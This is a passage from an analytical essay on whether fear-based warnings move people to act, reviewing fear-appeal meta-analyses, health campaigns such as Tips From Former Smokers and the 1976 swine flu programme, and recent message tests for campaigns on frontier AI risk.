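Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, reached a less encouraging conclusion. To find out whether the effect of threat depends on efficacy, they limited their analysis to experiments that measured behaviour and varied threat and efficacy independently, with different participants receiving each of the four combinations of strong or weak threat and strong or weak efficacy message. Only six studies qualified.

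In those six studies, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and efficacy changed behaviour only when threat was high (d = 0.71). Peters and colleagues recommend using threatening messages only if a pilot study shows that the campaign raises efficacy.

Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals work even without an efficacy statement, while Peters and colleagues found that threat has no effect when efficacy is low. Much of the disagreement disappears once we distinguish a missing efficacy statement from low efficacy. A smoker who sees a frightening advertisement with no advice still knows that quitting works. Tannenbaum and colleagues would have classed this advertisement as lacking an efficacy statement, but the smoker's efficacy may be quite high. In the kind of experiment Peters and colleagues wanted, the researcher deliberately lowers some people's efficacy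 by giving them a weak case for the remedy.

Some studies in the larger collection compared strong and weak efficacy directly, and most of their results match those of Peters and colleagues. In one anti-smoking experiment with more than 500 people, a stronger threat had no effect on intentions to quit when efficacy was low (d = −0.01) but a large effect when efficacy was high (d = 0.81). There are exceptions, including a study of exercise in which the threat worked best with no efficacy message.

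The two teams also measured different outcomes. Tannenbaum and colleagues counted attitudes and intentions as well as behaviour, and changing someone's mind about smoking is easier than getting them to stop. This difference probably explains less of the disagreement, since Tannenbaum's team also analysed the three outcomes separately and got broadly similar results.

The larger analysis is the better evidence on whether fear appeals usually work. It deserves less weight for extinction warnings than its size suggests, because most people already know what to do about smoking or sunburn, but not about an AI system that nobody can stop. An AI warning that doesn't mention a remedy is therefore closer to the low-efficacy condition in Peters and colleagues' six studies. Six studies is a small number, though, and in them, threat had no effect under low efficacy rather than backfiring.

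Neither average captures avoidance very well. Someone who stops reading about AI because a warning disturbed them may show the same attitudes and behaviour as someone who never saw the warning.

### Do reminders of death make people reject the warning?

Some people argue that extinction warnings fail because nobody wants to think about dying. The argument draws on terror management theory, according to which people cope with knowing they will die by holding on to their self-esteem and their culture's values. A reminder of death is supposed to set off two defences. People first push the thought away, for instance by finding fault with the information. Later, once they have stopped consciously thinking about death, they look for ways to feel that their lives are worthwhile.

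If this is right, a message that mentions death should be less persuasive straight away. It should also do badly when it asks people to give up something that makes them feel good about themselves, such as a suntan.

Tannenbaum and colleagues tested these ideas using the 89 samples whose messages contained the word "death". When researchers measured the outcome on the same day, these messages had an average effect of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for messages without the word. After more than two weeks, the averages were 0.35 and 0.46. So people who read about death still moved towards the recommendation, which is evidence against the claim that they reject such warnings.

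The researchers concluded that mentioning death made no difference, because the confidence intervals overlapped. This test is strict, since two averages can differ by more than chance even when their intervals overlap slightly. Going by the published intervals, the same-day gap of 0.18 is probably too large to be due to chance, although the researchers report that a second method of analysis also found no difference. The messages also covered different subjects, so something other than the word "death" may have caused the gap.

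The strongest support for the theory comes from messages that mentioned death and asked people to give up a source of self-esteem. These had an average effect of −0.11, compared with 0.48 for similar requests that didn't mention death. But the 0.48 comes from only six samples, and the true effect behind the −0.11 could be zero or slightly positive. If the pattern is real, extinction warnings might be least persuasive to people who take pride in building AI or using it well.

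The wider evidence for the theory is also shaky. The theory rests on many experiments in which people who had just written about their own death became more protective of their culture, for example by judging a critic of their country more harshly. In Many Labs 4, researchers at many laboratories repeated one of the classic experiments and did not find the effect, even where the original authors had advised on the design. Defenders replied that some laboratories had recruited fewer people than the project's plan required. The dispute doesn't show that the theory is false, but the evidence for it is too weak to justify avoiding the subject of extinction. Low efficacy is a better-supported reason to expect people to turn away.

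### Anger, and what a group can do

A warning about AI can make people afraid, angry, or both. People feel fear when they expect harm, and they usually want to get away from it. They feel anger when they think someone has wronged them or is about to, and they usually want to confront whoever is responsible. The message "AI could escape human control" is likely to frighten people, while "AI companies are risking your life to beat their competitors" gives them someone to be angry with.

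Witte treats anger as a form of fear control, meaning that people manage their fear instead of the danger. Her examples include residents near a nuclear reactor who hold angry protests. She also quotes a local activist who said of her campaign, "I stayed in it because I got so angry." Treating anger this way makes sense for AIDS prevention, because being angry at a leaflet protects nobody from infection, but it makes much less sense for political pressure. A mobiliser who wants a law on frontier AI would welcome an activist like that, yet under Witte's model the activist's behaviour counts as a failure to deal with the danger.

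The model has this gap because Witte designed it mainly for dangers that people can reduce themselves. It works well for compliance, such as installing a patch, but not for pressing a government to act. We can't learn much about anger from fear appeal research either, since most of the studies didn't even measure fear. Tannenbaum and colleagues acknowledge that other emotions, including anger, may account for part, and in some cases all, of the effect of fear appeals.

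In a 2008 meta-analysis of research on collective action (things people do together on behalf of a group), van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears found that people were more willing to take part if they felt their group was suffering an injustice, identified with the group, and believed it could succeed. Anger was an important part of the sense of injustice. Much of this research concerns disadvantaged groups that already had a strong shared identity, such as ethnic minorities or students facing higher fees. People who worry about AI may have little else in common, so it's uncertain how well the findings apply to them.

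Collective efficacy is the belief that the group can succeed, and it can be high even when individual efficacy is close to zero. People who know that their own letter won't change a law may still write if they expect thousands of others to write too.

The choice of efficacy questions can change the invented reader's result. With a petition, the extinction warning scored −5 because the reader doubted that one signature would do any good. If the questionnaire instead asked whether a large public campaign could get the law passed, and the reader answered 6 + 6, the efficacy total would rise to 24 and the score to +1. Rewording two questions would thus move the same person from fear control to danger control. Anyone who applies the scale to AI policy has to decide whether to ask about individual or collective efficacy, and for a licensing law collective efficacy is surely the relevant kind.

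### What to expect for frontier AI

For software updates and scam calls, the model predicts that a frightening message will work if it comes with a clear instruction, because the action is easy. Readers only have to install a particular update once, for example. *When information security depends on font size*, an experiment with nearly 1,500 participants, offers some support. People who got a prominent, highly threatening security warning reported more fear and stronger intentions to protect themselves than people who got a milder, less prominent one. The effects were small, and people who intend to protect a device may not do it.

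For an extinction warning with no remedy, the model predicts that people who don't believe it will ignore it, and people who do will avoid the subject or dismiss the messenger. More frightening detail won't help with either group. The unconvinced need reasons to think the danger is real and concerns them, while the frightened need something to do that could plausibly work.

The model is harder to apply when readers are asked only to consent to a measure that others carry out, such as restricting an AI system to vetted users, because they have no task to perform. The French poll suggests that people who live with a danger they can't control still want to know what the authorities would do about it. Explaining how vetting works might therefore still raise response efficacy and make people less inclined to avoid the subject.

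The fear appeal studies have not tested the prediction campaigners depend on most, that a severe AI threat combined with high collective efficacy will lead people to press for a law. Tannenbaum and colleagues stopped searching for studies in February 2015, long before the current debate about frontier AI. Of their 248 samples, 202 concerned health and only 13 concerned the environment or society, with an average effect of 0.24. A proper test would randomly vary the severity of the AI threat and the evidence that public campaigns can change AI policy. It would then record who contacts a legislator and who stops following news about AI.

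## What mass health campaigns achieved and where they failed

Most fear appeal experiments tested messages on people who had agreed to take part, whereas a public campaign has to reach people who are busy with something else. Health agencies have run many such campaigns, sometimes with very large budgets, and researchers have measured what the public did afterwards.

### The average campaign

Health campaigns have a small effect on behaviour on average. Snyder and Hamilton (2000), in *U.S. health campaign effectiveness*, combined the results of 48 American campaigns and found an average correlation of r = 0.09 between the campaign and the behaviour it promoted. They translate this as roughly 9% more people doing the promoted behaviour after the campaign than before. They also think many evaluations miss real effects because those effects are too small to detect.

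Snyder published a later version with a larger team in 2004, which broke the average down by behaviour:

| Behaviour | Average effect (r) |
|---|---|
| Wearing a seat belt | 0.15 |
| Looking after one's teeth | 0.13 |
| Drinking less alcohol | 0.09 |
| Preventing heart disease | 0.05 |
| Smoking | 0.05 |
| Breast and cervical cancer screening | 0.04 |
| Sexual behaviour | 0.04 |

Turning r directly into a percentage works best for things that about half of people do, and it exaggerates the effect for rarer behaviour. If about 5% of smokers quit in a given period, an r of 0.05 means about two extra quitters per hundred.

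Seat belt campaigns probably rank highest because putting one on takes a second and the police can fine people who don't. Campaigns that involved enforcement generally did better. Quitting smoking is much harder, since nicotine is addictive and smokers have to keep resisting it.

### Anti-smoking advertisements that offered help

In March 2012 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) launched Tips From Former Smokers, the first federally funded national anti-smoking campaign. For three months, graphic television advertisements showed former smokers describing what smoking had done to them. Along with this appeal to fear, the CDC promoted evidence-based help with quitting, including a national telephone line.

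*Effect of the first federally funded US antismoking national media campaign* (McAfee, Davis and colleagues, 2013) surveyed 3,051 smokers and 2,220 non-smokers before and after the campaign, then applied the changes to the whole population. The researchers estimated that 1.6 million smokers tried to quit because of the advertisements and that more than 200,000 of them were not smoking just after the campaign. They expected more than 100,000 to stop for good. The CDC had hoped for 500,000 attempts and 50,000 successes, according to Medical Xpress' *More than 100,000 Americans quit smoking due to national media campaign* (2013).

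The campaign cost $54 million, or about $34 for each attempt to quit and up to $540 for each person expected to quit permanently. Only about one attempt in sixteen was likely to last, so the campaign looks much less successful when judged by permanent quitting than by attempts.

Consultant360's *U.S. anti-smoking ads tied to 1.6 million quit attempts* points out that a before-and-after comparison can't prove that the advertisements caused the change. McAfee told Reuters that his team had looked for other anti-smoking campaigns in the same months and ruled out a seasonal effect. These checks make other explanations less likely but don't exclude them all. The team also had to rely on smokers' own reports to judge whether seeing more advertisements led to more attempts to quit, as McAfee and several of the same colleagues acknowledged in *Increasing the dose of television advertising in a national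 antismoking media campaign* (2015).

Later researchers avoided that problem by comparing how much Tips advertising each local television market received. Earlier evaluations had depended on online panels, so Davis, Murphy-Hoefer and colleagues (2019) used a large federal health survey in *Evidence of the Impact of the Tips From Former Smokers Campaign*. They also found more quit attempts in markets with more advertising.

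The CDC repeated the campaign in later years, and the estimated benefits grew. *Impact of the Tips From Former Smokers Campaign on Population-Level Smoking Cessation* (Murphy-Hoefer, Davis and colleagues, 2018) estimated that about 522,000 people quit for at least six months between 2012 and 2015. *Association Between the Tips From Former Smokers Campaign and Smoking Cessation* (Murphy-Hoefer, Davis and colleagues, 2020) extended the period to 2018 and estimated 16.4 million quit attempts and 1,005,419 sustained quits. Nobody can know the total that precisely, because it is scaled up from survey answers. CDC staff also helped write these papers, and the CDC had an interest in the result. Even so, different surveys and methods also indicate that the campaign helped people quit, and it would look like a failure only if the true number were a small fraction of the estimate.

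### An anti-drug campaign that may have made things worse

The National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign achieved much less with far more money. Congress gave it $1.225 billion between 1998 and 2004, according to GAO's *ONDCP Media Campaign* (2006), a review by the US government's official auditor. The Office of National Drug Control Policy ran the campaign, which addressed children aged 9 to 18 and their parents. Some advertisements taught children how to refuse drugs. Others told them that most young people don't use drugs, or described what marijuana might do to their health, schoolwork and relationship with their parents.

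*Evaluation of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign* (Orwin, Cadell and colleagues, 2006) found that 77% of young people and 72% of parents remembered coming across at least one anti-drug message a week. Both groups generally liked the campaign's advertisements.

The effect was harder to measure, because the campaign was national and the evaluators couldn't keep a random group of children from seeing it. They also had no survey from before it began. Instead, they interviewed the same children and parents up to four times between 1999 and 2004, and compared children who had seen many advertisements with otherwise similar children who had seen fewer.

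Orwin and colleagues found little evidence that the campaign helped young people. Children who saw more advertisements were no less likely to start using marijuana and, if they already used it, no more likely to stop. For most of the period, children with more exposure later perceived less social disapproval of marijuana. Robert Hornik, whose team had written the earlier evaluation reports, reached a similar conclusion with colleagues in a 2008 journal article. Most of their analyses showed no effect, but in one round of interviews, greater exposure predicted a slightly weaker intention to avoid marijuana.

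The advertisements may have made marijuana seem more popular. A child who keeps seeing warnings about drugs could reasonably conclude that many other children take them. Drug Policy Facts' *Evaluation Shows Poor Results for ONDCP Youth Antidrug Media Campaign* quotes the evaluators offering this as a possible explanation. If they are right, telling students that all their classmates let chatbots do their thinking carries a similar risk.

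The evidence that the campaign led children to try marijuana is much weaker than the evidence that it had no benefit. GAO notes that the effect appeared in one round of interviews and, over the whole campaign, in certain groups, such as girls and 12½- to 13-year-olds. The evaluators looked at many groups and outcomes, so a few unfavourable results could have appeared by chance.

The drug office objected that the study was badly suited to measuring the campaign's effect, and that the campaign had since changed. GAO's own social scientists examined the methods and judged the findings credible. They also pointed out that earlier changes hadn't worked. In October 2002 the drug office started testing its television advertisements before broadcasting them and aimed them at slightly older teenagers. It also focused all its youth advertising on the harmful consequences of marijuana. The evaluators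 still found no benefit, even with this stronger emphasis on danger.

A later redesign of the campaign may have done better. Slater and colleagues studied a version that presented avoiding marijuana as a way to be independent and pursue one's ambitions. They report, in a passage reproduced in Drug War Facts' *Evaluation of Revamped Media Campaign*, that young people who saw more of it were less likely to take up marijuana. This study also relied on what young people remembered seeing, so it is no stronger than the studies that found no benefit. But it suggests that the earlier failure was partly due to the messages, and that anti-drug advertising isn't bound to fail.

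The evaluators found favourable effects on four of five outcomes for parents, including talking to their children about drugs, which was supposed to protect the children. But they found little sign that this changed what the children believed or did. Campaigns that ask people to write to legislators could likewise persuade people to write without changing what the legislators do.

### COVID-19 advertisements on social media

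When COVID-19 vaccines arrived, health organisations could test their messages on a larger scale than any earlier campaign. *Digital public health interventions at scale* (Athey, Grabarz and colleagues, 2023) analysed 819 randomised experiments on Facebook and Instagram between December 2020 and November 2021. The 174 organisations involved spent $39.4 million on advertisements that reached 2.1 billion people. The platforms randomly assigned users to see the advertisements or not, then asked some of them a survey question.

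Across all the questions, the advertisements increased the share of favourable answers by 0.55 percentage points, from a starting point of 55.7%. A typical experiment was far too small to detect such a tiny change. But 0.55% of 2.1 billion people is about 11.6 million, so the cost works out at $3.41 per person influenced.

The effect depended heavily on what the survey asked:

| Survey question | Change in percentage points | Cost per person influenced |
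|---|---|---|
| Do you know where to get a vaccine locally? | +1.23 | $0.77 |
| Would people whose opinion you value approve? | +0.81 | $1.00 |
| Is a vaccine safe for people like you? | +0.62 | $3.20 |
| Is it effective? | +0.45 (possibly chance) | $2.43 |
| Is it important for preventing the spread? | +0.43 | $2.41 |
| Is the advertiser a trustworthy source? | +0.12 (possibly chance) | $11.69 |
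| How likely are you to get vaccinated? | +0.10 (possibly chance) | $17.14 |

The advertisements were better at teaching people where to get a vaccine than at making them want one. This is only weak evidence for explanatory messages, because a clinic's location is very simple information. People can learn it without understanding the vaccine's risks and benefits, let alone the arguments for and against a pause in AI training.

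The estimated effect on willingness to get vaccinated is also very uncertain. Only 40 of the 819 experiments measured it, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 0.7 points to a rise of 0.9. Athey and colleagues would have needed thousands of such experiments to detect an effect as small as their estimate. We therefore can't conclude that the advertisements failed to persuade anyone to get vaccinated.

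Athey and colleagues also estimated a cost of $5.68 for each additional vaccination, which deserves much less confidence than the $3.41. They had no data on whether people in the experiments got vaccinated, so they compared American counties and found about 0.6 extra vaccinations for each extra favourable survey answer. Dividing $3.41 by 0.6 gives $5.68. This assumes that favourable answers produced by advertising lead to vaccinations at the same rate. But people in a county may answer favourably because they already trust doctors, and an advertisement that tells someone where a clinic is doesn't give them that trust. The same division applied to the $17.14 for willingness gives about $29, and the real figure could be far higher because the effect on willingness may be zero.

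The researchers had ties to Meta, which owns both platforms. One owned Meta shares, and the company paid for another's work on the project. But they included almost every relevant experiment on the platforms, so they could have omitted few disappointing ones.

Other trials counted vaccinations directly. Athey and colleagues cite an experiment in which YouTube advertisements in randomly chosen American counties cost about $1 per extra vaccination. They also cite a Californian trial of text reminders to people who had just become eligible. A reminder after one day raised the vaccination rate by 3.57 percentage points, and another after eight days raised it by 1.06. The reminders may have done so much better than the average advertisement because they reached people when they could act. Paying people was more expensive. Estimates for Ohio's vaccine lottery were $49 and $68 per extra vaccination,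 although other researchers dispute whether it worked. Another study of incentives put the cost at around $400.

Commercial advertisers usually get bigger effects for their money. In a comparable analysis of 2,892 advertising experiments, intentions to buy rose by about 10% of their starting level, while favourable answers about vaccines rose by about 1%. AI campaigners should probably expect results closer to the vaccine figure, because many people have already made up their minds about AI, as they have about vaccines.

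### The swine flu epidemic that never came

Unlike the officials behind Tips, who knew that smoking kills, American health officials in 1976 had to decide on a much larger programme without knowing whether the danger would materialise.

Early that year, several hundred soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught influenza. One left his sickbed to go on a forced march, collapsed and died. Harvey Fineberg, who later investigated the affair, told WNYC Studios that scientists found the soldier had a swine flu virus of the same type that had caused the pandemic of 1918–19. Nobody had seen swine flu in humans since the 1920s, according to Government Executive's *Flu's Fine Line* (2009), so most people probably had little immunity.

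The government decided to vaccinate nearly everyone in the country. President Ford announced the programme himself, which made him its most prominent promoter. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study commissioned by the next administration, describes delays, administrative trouble and legal complications. The question of who would be liable if the vaccine harmed people reached Congress.

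Vaccination began in the autumn, and more than 40 million people received the vaccine. Doctors then linked it to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that often paralyses people and sometimes kills them. The government stopped the programme and withheld the remaining vaccine. In February 1977 the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, had to decide whether to release it. Swine flu never reappeared, but the vaccine can't have been the reason, because most Americans were never vaccinated. The health authorities had lost much of their credibility.

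#### Was the decision reasonable?

Officials could have defended the programme by saying that they had to act before they could be certain. If they had waited and the virus had behaved as it did in 1918, they would have failed to protect people they could have protected. Government Executive describes the president as trying to avoid both neglecting his duty to protect the public and giving people an unnecessary and possibly harmful treatment. Neuzil (2009), writing during a later swine flu pandemic, quotes a report on the Fort Dix outbreak that calls the virus "capricious" and "our remedies imperfect". It would be unfair to judge the officials only by the outcome, because a good decision under uncertainty can turn out badly.

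As an alternative to vaccinating everyone or doing nothing, Russell Alexander, one of the government's expert advisers, suggested making the vaccine and storing it until a dangerous pandemic was clearly under way. He later told Neustadt and Fineberg that one should always be "conservative about putting foreign material into the human body". He made the suggestion so mildly at the meeting that other members barely remembered it.

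Alexander's option changes the calculation. Let *p* be the chance that the virus spreads, *D* the extra harm if people have to wait for stored vaccine, and *C* the harm from vaccinating everyone in advance. Vaccinating in advance is better only if:

**p × D > C**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials put the chance of a pandemic at 2%, that waiting to vaccinate would lead to 50,000 extra deaths if one came, and that they consider the harm from vaccinating everyone as bad as 500 deaths. Vaccinating everyone would save an expected 0.02 × 50,000 = 1,000 lives, so they should go ahead. If months then pass without new cases and the chance falls to 0.5%, it would save an expected 250 lives, so they should keep the vaccine in storage.

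The main disagreement is about *D*. Influenza spreads quickly and vaccinating 200 million people takes a long time, so waiting might have been very harmful. Defenders of the programme can reasonably say that Alexander underestimated this. But their argument is a stronger case for producing the vaccine than for injecting it months later, when the virus had still not spread. Neustadt and Fineberg conclude that officials should prepare in advance to review a programme like this. They also considered it obvious that the president should not have been its public face, presumably because a president finds it harder than an official to admit that a programme is no longer needed.

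#### Warning about something that may not happen

The swine flu programme is a useful comparison for AI warnings because it shows what can happen when a justified warning looks wrong afterwards. At a 2% risk, the event doesn't happen 49 times out of 50, so communicators who make the danger sound certain will nearly always look foolish, even if they were right to act. If they give the probability at the start and say what would make them change course, people have a fairer way to judge them later. Their reputation may still suffer, since many people will remember only that nothing happened.

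Warnings that AI might escape human control are also harder to judge than warnings of a flu epidemic. Everyone can see whether the epidemic came once the flu season ends, but the AI warnings have no end date. Critics can call them false alarms after any quiet year, and believers can always say the disaster is still to come. Communicators can reduce this problem by warning about a particular model or ability and setting a date to look at the evidence again.

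If-then commitments, which tie safeguards to a model's abilities, resemble Alexander's proposal. They let a company prepare safeguards without taking on the full burden immediately. As with the vaccine, this works only if people notice the danger in time and can put the safeguards in place quickly. If a model could cause serious harm within hours of acquiring a new ability, *D* would be very large and waiting for the evidence would be a mistake.

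### When campaigns work, and which AI measures qualify

These campaigns suggest four conditions for success, but the campaigns differ in so many ways that nobody can separate the effect of each condition. The evidence is better for some conditions than for others.

Tips and the vaccine campaigns each asked for one known action. Tips asked smokers to quit, and the vaccine campaigns asked people to get vaccinated. The anti-drug campaign asked most of its audience to keep avoiding drugs, and it used several different arguments. It's hard to tell whether these differences contributed to its failure, but a message that asks for one action is at least easier to follow and to test.

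Making help available alongside the message has some of the strongest support. A review described in The Community Guide's *New Publications Show Health Communication Works* found that campaigns can change behaviour when organisers also give away or discount related products, such as bicycle helmets, condoms or nicotine replacement. Smokers who saw the Tips campaign could call a helpline, and people who received the Californian text messages could already get the vaccine.

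**Long exposure** doesn't make an ineffective message work, although people need to see a message often enough to remember it. Tips ran for years, and more advertising was associated with more attempts to quit smoking. The anti-drug campaign also ran for years and reached most of its audience every week, but it didn't work. Snyder and Hamilton found larger effects for campaigns that lasted a year or less, perhaps because people stop noticing a familiar message or because agencies run longer campaigns on harder problems.

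Anti-smoking campaigns had settled evidence of harm, while the swine flu programme depended on a forecast. Settled evidence mainly protects a campaign from having to reverse its advice. It isn't enough to persuade everyone, as the small effects of the COVID-19 advertisements show.

The table applies these conditions to the protective measures for frontier AI. "Long exposure" here means that campaigners could repeat the same message for years before it went out of date.

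| Protective measure | One known action | Available help | Long exposure | Settled evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt software updates | Yes | Yes, while the maker supports the device | Yes | Yes |
| Checks against voice-clone fraud | Yes | Yes, a number the person already has | Yes | Yes |
| Identity checks and restricted access | No, mostly consent | Partly, if blocked users can apply for access | Partly, as models change quickly | Partly, since open-weight models may catch up |
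| Monitoring of use | No, mostly consent | Partly, if users can appeal against a block | Partly, as models change quickly | Partly, since users can switch to unmonitored models |
| Screening of DNA synthesis orders | Only supporting a law | Only if there is a bill to support | Yes | Partly, since new designs may get through |
| Slower release | No, mostly consent | No | No, as each release is a separate decision | No |
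| Pause in training | Only supporting a law or agreement | Only if there is a specific proposal | Partly, if the proposal stays the same | No |
| Temporary loss of AI services | Yes, keeping a fallback | Partly, for those who have one | Yes beforehand, no in an emergency | No, since the worst cases are hypothetical |

Only installing software updates and checking suspicious calls clearly meet all four conditions. Campaigns for them could change the behavior of a few extra people in every hundred, as a decent health campaign does. Changing the default may achieve more, because if a manufacturer sells phones with automatic updates turned on, the owners don't need to see an advertisement.

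The remaining measures don't fully qualify, for different reasons. Screening DNA orders comes closer than a pause in training because it has a stable message and an obvious political request, while experts disagree about both the danger a pause would address and whether it is the right remedy. This doesn't prove that a political campaign would fail, because all four bodies of evidence are about getting people to change their own behaviour or accept a vaccine. None tested whether a campaign can get the public to demand a law.

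Campaigners can create some of the missing conditions themselves. A group that wants compulsory DNA screening can give supporters one action and help them take it, by drafting a bill, telling them which legislator to contact and providing a letter to adapt. But it can't settle the evidence, which takes more research and, for some risks, may not be possible until something goes wrong.

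## Which AI messages move people to act

Health campaigns mostly ask people to change their own behaviour, whereas campaigners on frontier AI usually want signatures, letters and votes. Researchers have recently begun to test which warnings about AI lead people to take these actions. In two of these tests, warnings of human extinction were the least effective. The two tests found different things about what works better, and they measured action in very different ways.

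### Picking the most compelling of four messages

For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed 1,063 people online in October 2025 to find out which messages would make Americans most likely to sign a petition or contact their representative. The survey covered 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk (here, mainly the risk that AI wipes out humanity).

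The researchers used best-worst scaling, also called MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. This forces people to choose, whereas many would rate every message highly on an ordinary scale.

The simplest way to score a message is:

**score = (times picked as best − times picked as worst) ÷ times shown**

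Each of 1,063 people answered 15 questions that showed four messages each, so messages appeared 63,780 times in total, or about 3,500 times each. In an invented example, people pick a message about jobs as best 1,120 times and as worst 770 times, so its score is (1,120 − 770) ÷ 3,500 = +0.10. If everyone picked at random, each message would be picked as best a quarter of the time and as worst equally often, and would score zero.

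Messages about jobs did best in the real survey, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly. People were more likely to pick the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as worst, and existential risk had the lowest average of all. The paper's abstract calls it the weakest theme "across all demographics", but it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

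With only three messages per theme, one bad message can greatly lower a theme's average. In the mental health theme, a message about an AI therapist making someone doubt what was real did very badly, and without it the theme's average rises to zero. Other sentences about extinction might also have done better or worse than the three in the survey.

The scores are also relative. Every question produces one best and one worst message, so the average across all 18 messages is about zero however good they are. A positive or negative score therefore doesn't show whether a message would persuade many people or hardly anyone. We can't measure that from this survey because it had no comparison group that saw no message.

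A low score can even hide a message that is good at recruiting activists. Take two invented messages that each appeared 1,000 times:

| Invented message | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which divides people | 300 | 450 | −0.15 |
| B, which few people mind | 150 | 100 | +0.05 |

B wins, but A would recruit twice as many people if people only act on a message they consider the best of the four. Extinction warnings may well be like A. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that early warnings of mortal danger moved the people who now work on AI safety, but suggest that these people are unusual. A campaign that needs a majority of voters should worry about everyone who picked A as worst, while one that needs a few thousand committed volunteers might not have to.

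### People misjudge what will move them

Respondents also may not act on the message they picked as compelling. They were predicting their own reactions, and some may have picked the message they found easiest to believe.

A field trial on climate change suggests that people can be badly wrong about which messages will move them to act. Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026) tested adverts for a talk by the protest group Extinction Rebellion. The adverts showed climate damage, protests or a diverse group of participants, and either told people to do something or asked them gently. According to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, people said that gentle and polite messages would motivate them. But when the researchers tried the adverts on 350,000 people, urgency, local floods and direct instructions worked better.

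Shreedhar concluded that "asking nicely backfires". That is a bit strong, since a gentle advert that attracts fewer people than an urgent one may still attract more than no advert. But the researchers would have chosen the wrong adverts if they had relied on what people said. The same could be true of the American survey, where nobody had to sign anything or contact anyone.

*UK Compass*, the report on British attitudes to AI, has a similar limitation, because it measured how persuasive people found messages and not whether they acted on them. Participants rated five policy messages moment by moment as they heard them. The highest-rated messages named who was responsible, what would happen and what should be done about it. This is useful advice for a speechwriter, and it fits the research on efficacy.

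### A British trial with a real petition

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action. In a March 2026 trial, it randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to different arguments about harm from AI. The 11 arguments covered harms such as job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance, environmental damage and extinction.

The lab summarized its own results in Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*. Environmental harm reportedly scored highest on the lab's index of willingness to act, at 100, while job losses scored 58 and extinction came last at 14. More than a quarter of participants reportedly signed a real petition for AI regulation.

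These scores can make a modest difference look large. A score of 100 can't mean that everybody acted, and a score of 14 doesn't have to mean that only a seventh as many people acted after reading about extinction as after reading about the environment. Suppose, hypothetically, that 22% of people sign without reading any argument, 29% sign after reading about the environment and 23% sign after reading about extinction. An index based on the extra signatures would give the environment 100 for its seven points and extinction 14 for its one, although the two groups differ by only six people in every hundred.

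If the lab divided people evenly, about 315 read each argument. If a quarter of each group signed, a gap of up to about seven percentage points between two arguments could easily be due to chance, so neighbouring places in the ranking don't mean much.

In its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab planned to measure both intentions and real actions, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group. It also warned that messages that work in a controlled setting might not work outside it. Most people who read a message in a survey, where researchers put it in front of them, would scroll past it on a phone.

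Even so, this is better evidence of what people do than the American survey. Extinction came last in both studies despite the different countries and methods, which is reassuring, but there are many ways of writing about extinction that neither study tested.

### Why worry about jobs may not lead to action

Messages about jobs ranked first in the American survey but well behind messages about the environment in the British study. These results are compatible, because the American survey tested six themes and the environment was not one of them.

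More surprisingly, the British ranking differs greatly from what people say they worry about. *Mass unemployment, civil unrest* (Desmarais, 2026) reports a King's College London survey of more than 4,500 people, in which seven in ten were worried about the economic effects of AI job losses. Americans also worry more about AI's effect on the economy than its effect on the environment. In Chapman University's annual survey of fears, described in Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), AI harming the political process came third and AI hurting the economy came seventh. AI hurting the environment was just behind high medical bills, which came eighteenth.

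The focus groups run by Trippenbach and colleagues offer a possible explanation. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat from AI to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A petition won't seem very relevant to someone who believes the remedy for losing their job to AI is retraining. A campaigner could test this by adding to the jobs message a sentence about what a government could do.

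Environmental campaigns can often point to a decision that a council or minister has yet to make. Each data centre needs planning permission and often a water permit, so opponents know whom to write to. Truthout cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, compared with 53% who opposed a nuclear power plant. In the Dutch town of Zeewolde, residents and activists fought a data centre that Meta proposed in 2021. The council approved it that December, but a party that opposed it then won the local elections. The Dutch Senate blocked the sale of state land for the site, and Meta had given up by July 2022.

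That can't fully explain the trial's result, because the petition concerned AI regulation in general, not a particular building. The lab's article argues for organising against data centres, so it focuses on campaigns that won, though it also includes Ireland. There, the grid operator paused new data centres around Dublin because it feared blackouts, and the pause lapsed in 2025.

In an experiment with 2,142 Americans, Brodeur and colleagues found that negative messages about AI's environmental impact raised support for regulation and lowered support for government subsidies. It hardly mattered whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist.

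#### Acting, but for which measure?

The larger difficulty for someone worried about frontier AI is that these people have other goals. Residents who stop a data centre because of its water use protect their water, and may slow AI development slightly if the company can't build elsewhere. But they haven't asked anyone to test models before release, restrict who can use them or screen DNA orders.

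Trippenbach and colleagues think mobilising people on nearby harms could still lead to protection against extreme ones. Their example is the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. Public anger about these deaths could lead to requirements for safety tests before release, independent audits and liability. Governments could then apply the same requirements to more dangerous abilities. They compare this with environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a single agenda.

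They acknowledge that it could fail because politicians might impose an age limit on chatbots and consider the matter closed. It seems more likely to work where the same rule addresses both harms, as an audit requirement might, than where the remedies are unrelated. The message tests can't settle this, because they measured whether people would act and not which laws followed. The lower score for extinction also doesn't show that it is the wrong theme for every request, since a petition for a pause in training makes little sense to someone who has only heard about water use.

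### Was anger the cause?

Truthout reports that anger was the emotion "most strongly associated with action" in the British trial, ahead of fear and anxiety. This evidence is correlational, so it does not show that campaigners would move more people to act by making them angry.

The lab randomly assigned the arguments, so differences between the groups are probably due to what they read. Angrier participants were more willing to act, but the lab did not randomly assign anger, so anger may not have been the cause. People who already distrusted technology companies might have been both angrier and more likely to sign, whatever they read. To test whether anger moves people to act, researchers would have to randomly assign people an angry or a calm version of the same argument, check that the angry version made them angrier without also changing what they believed, and compare the signatures.

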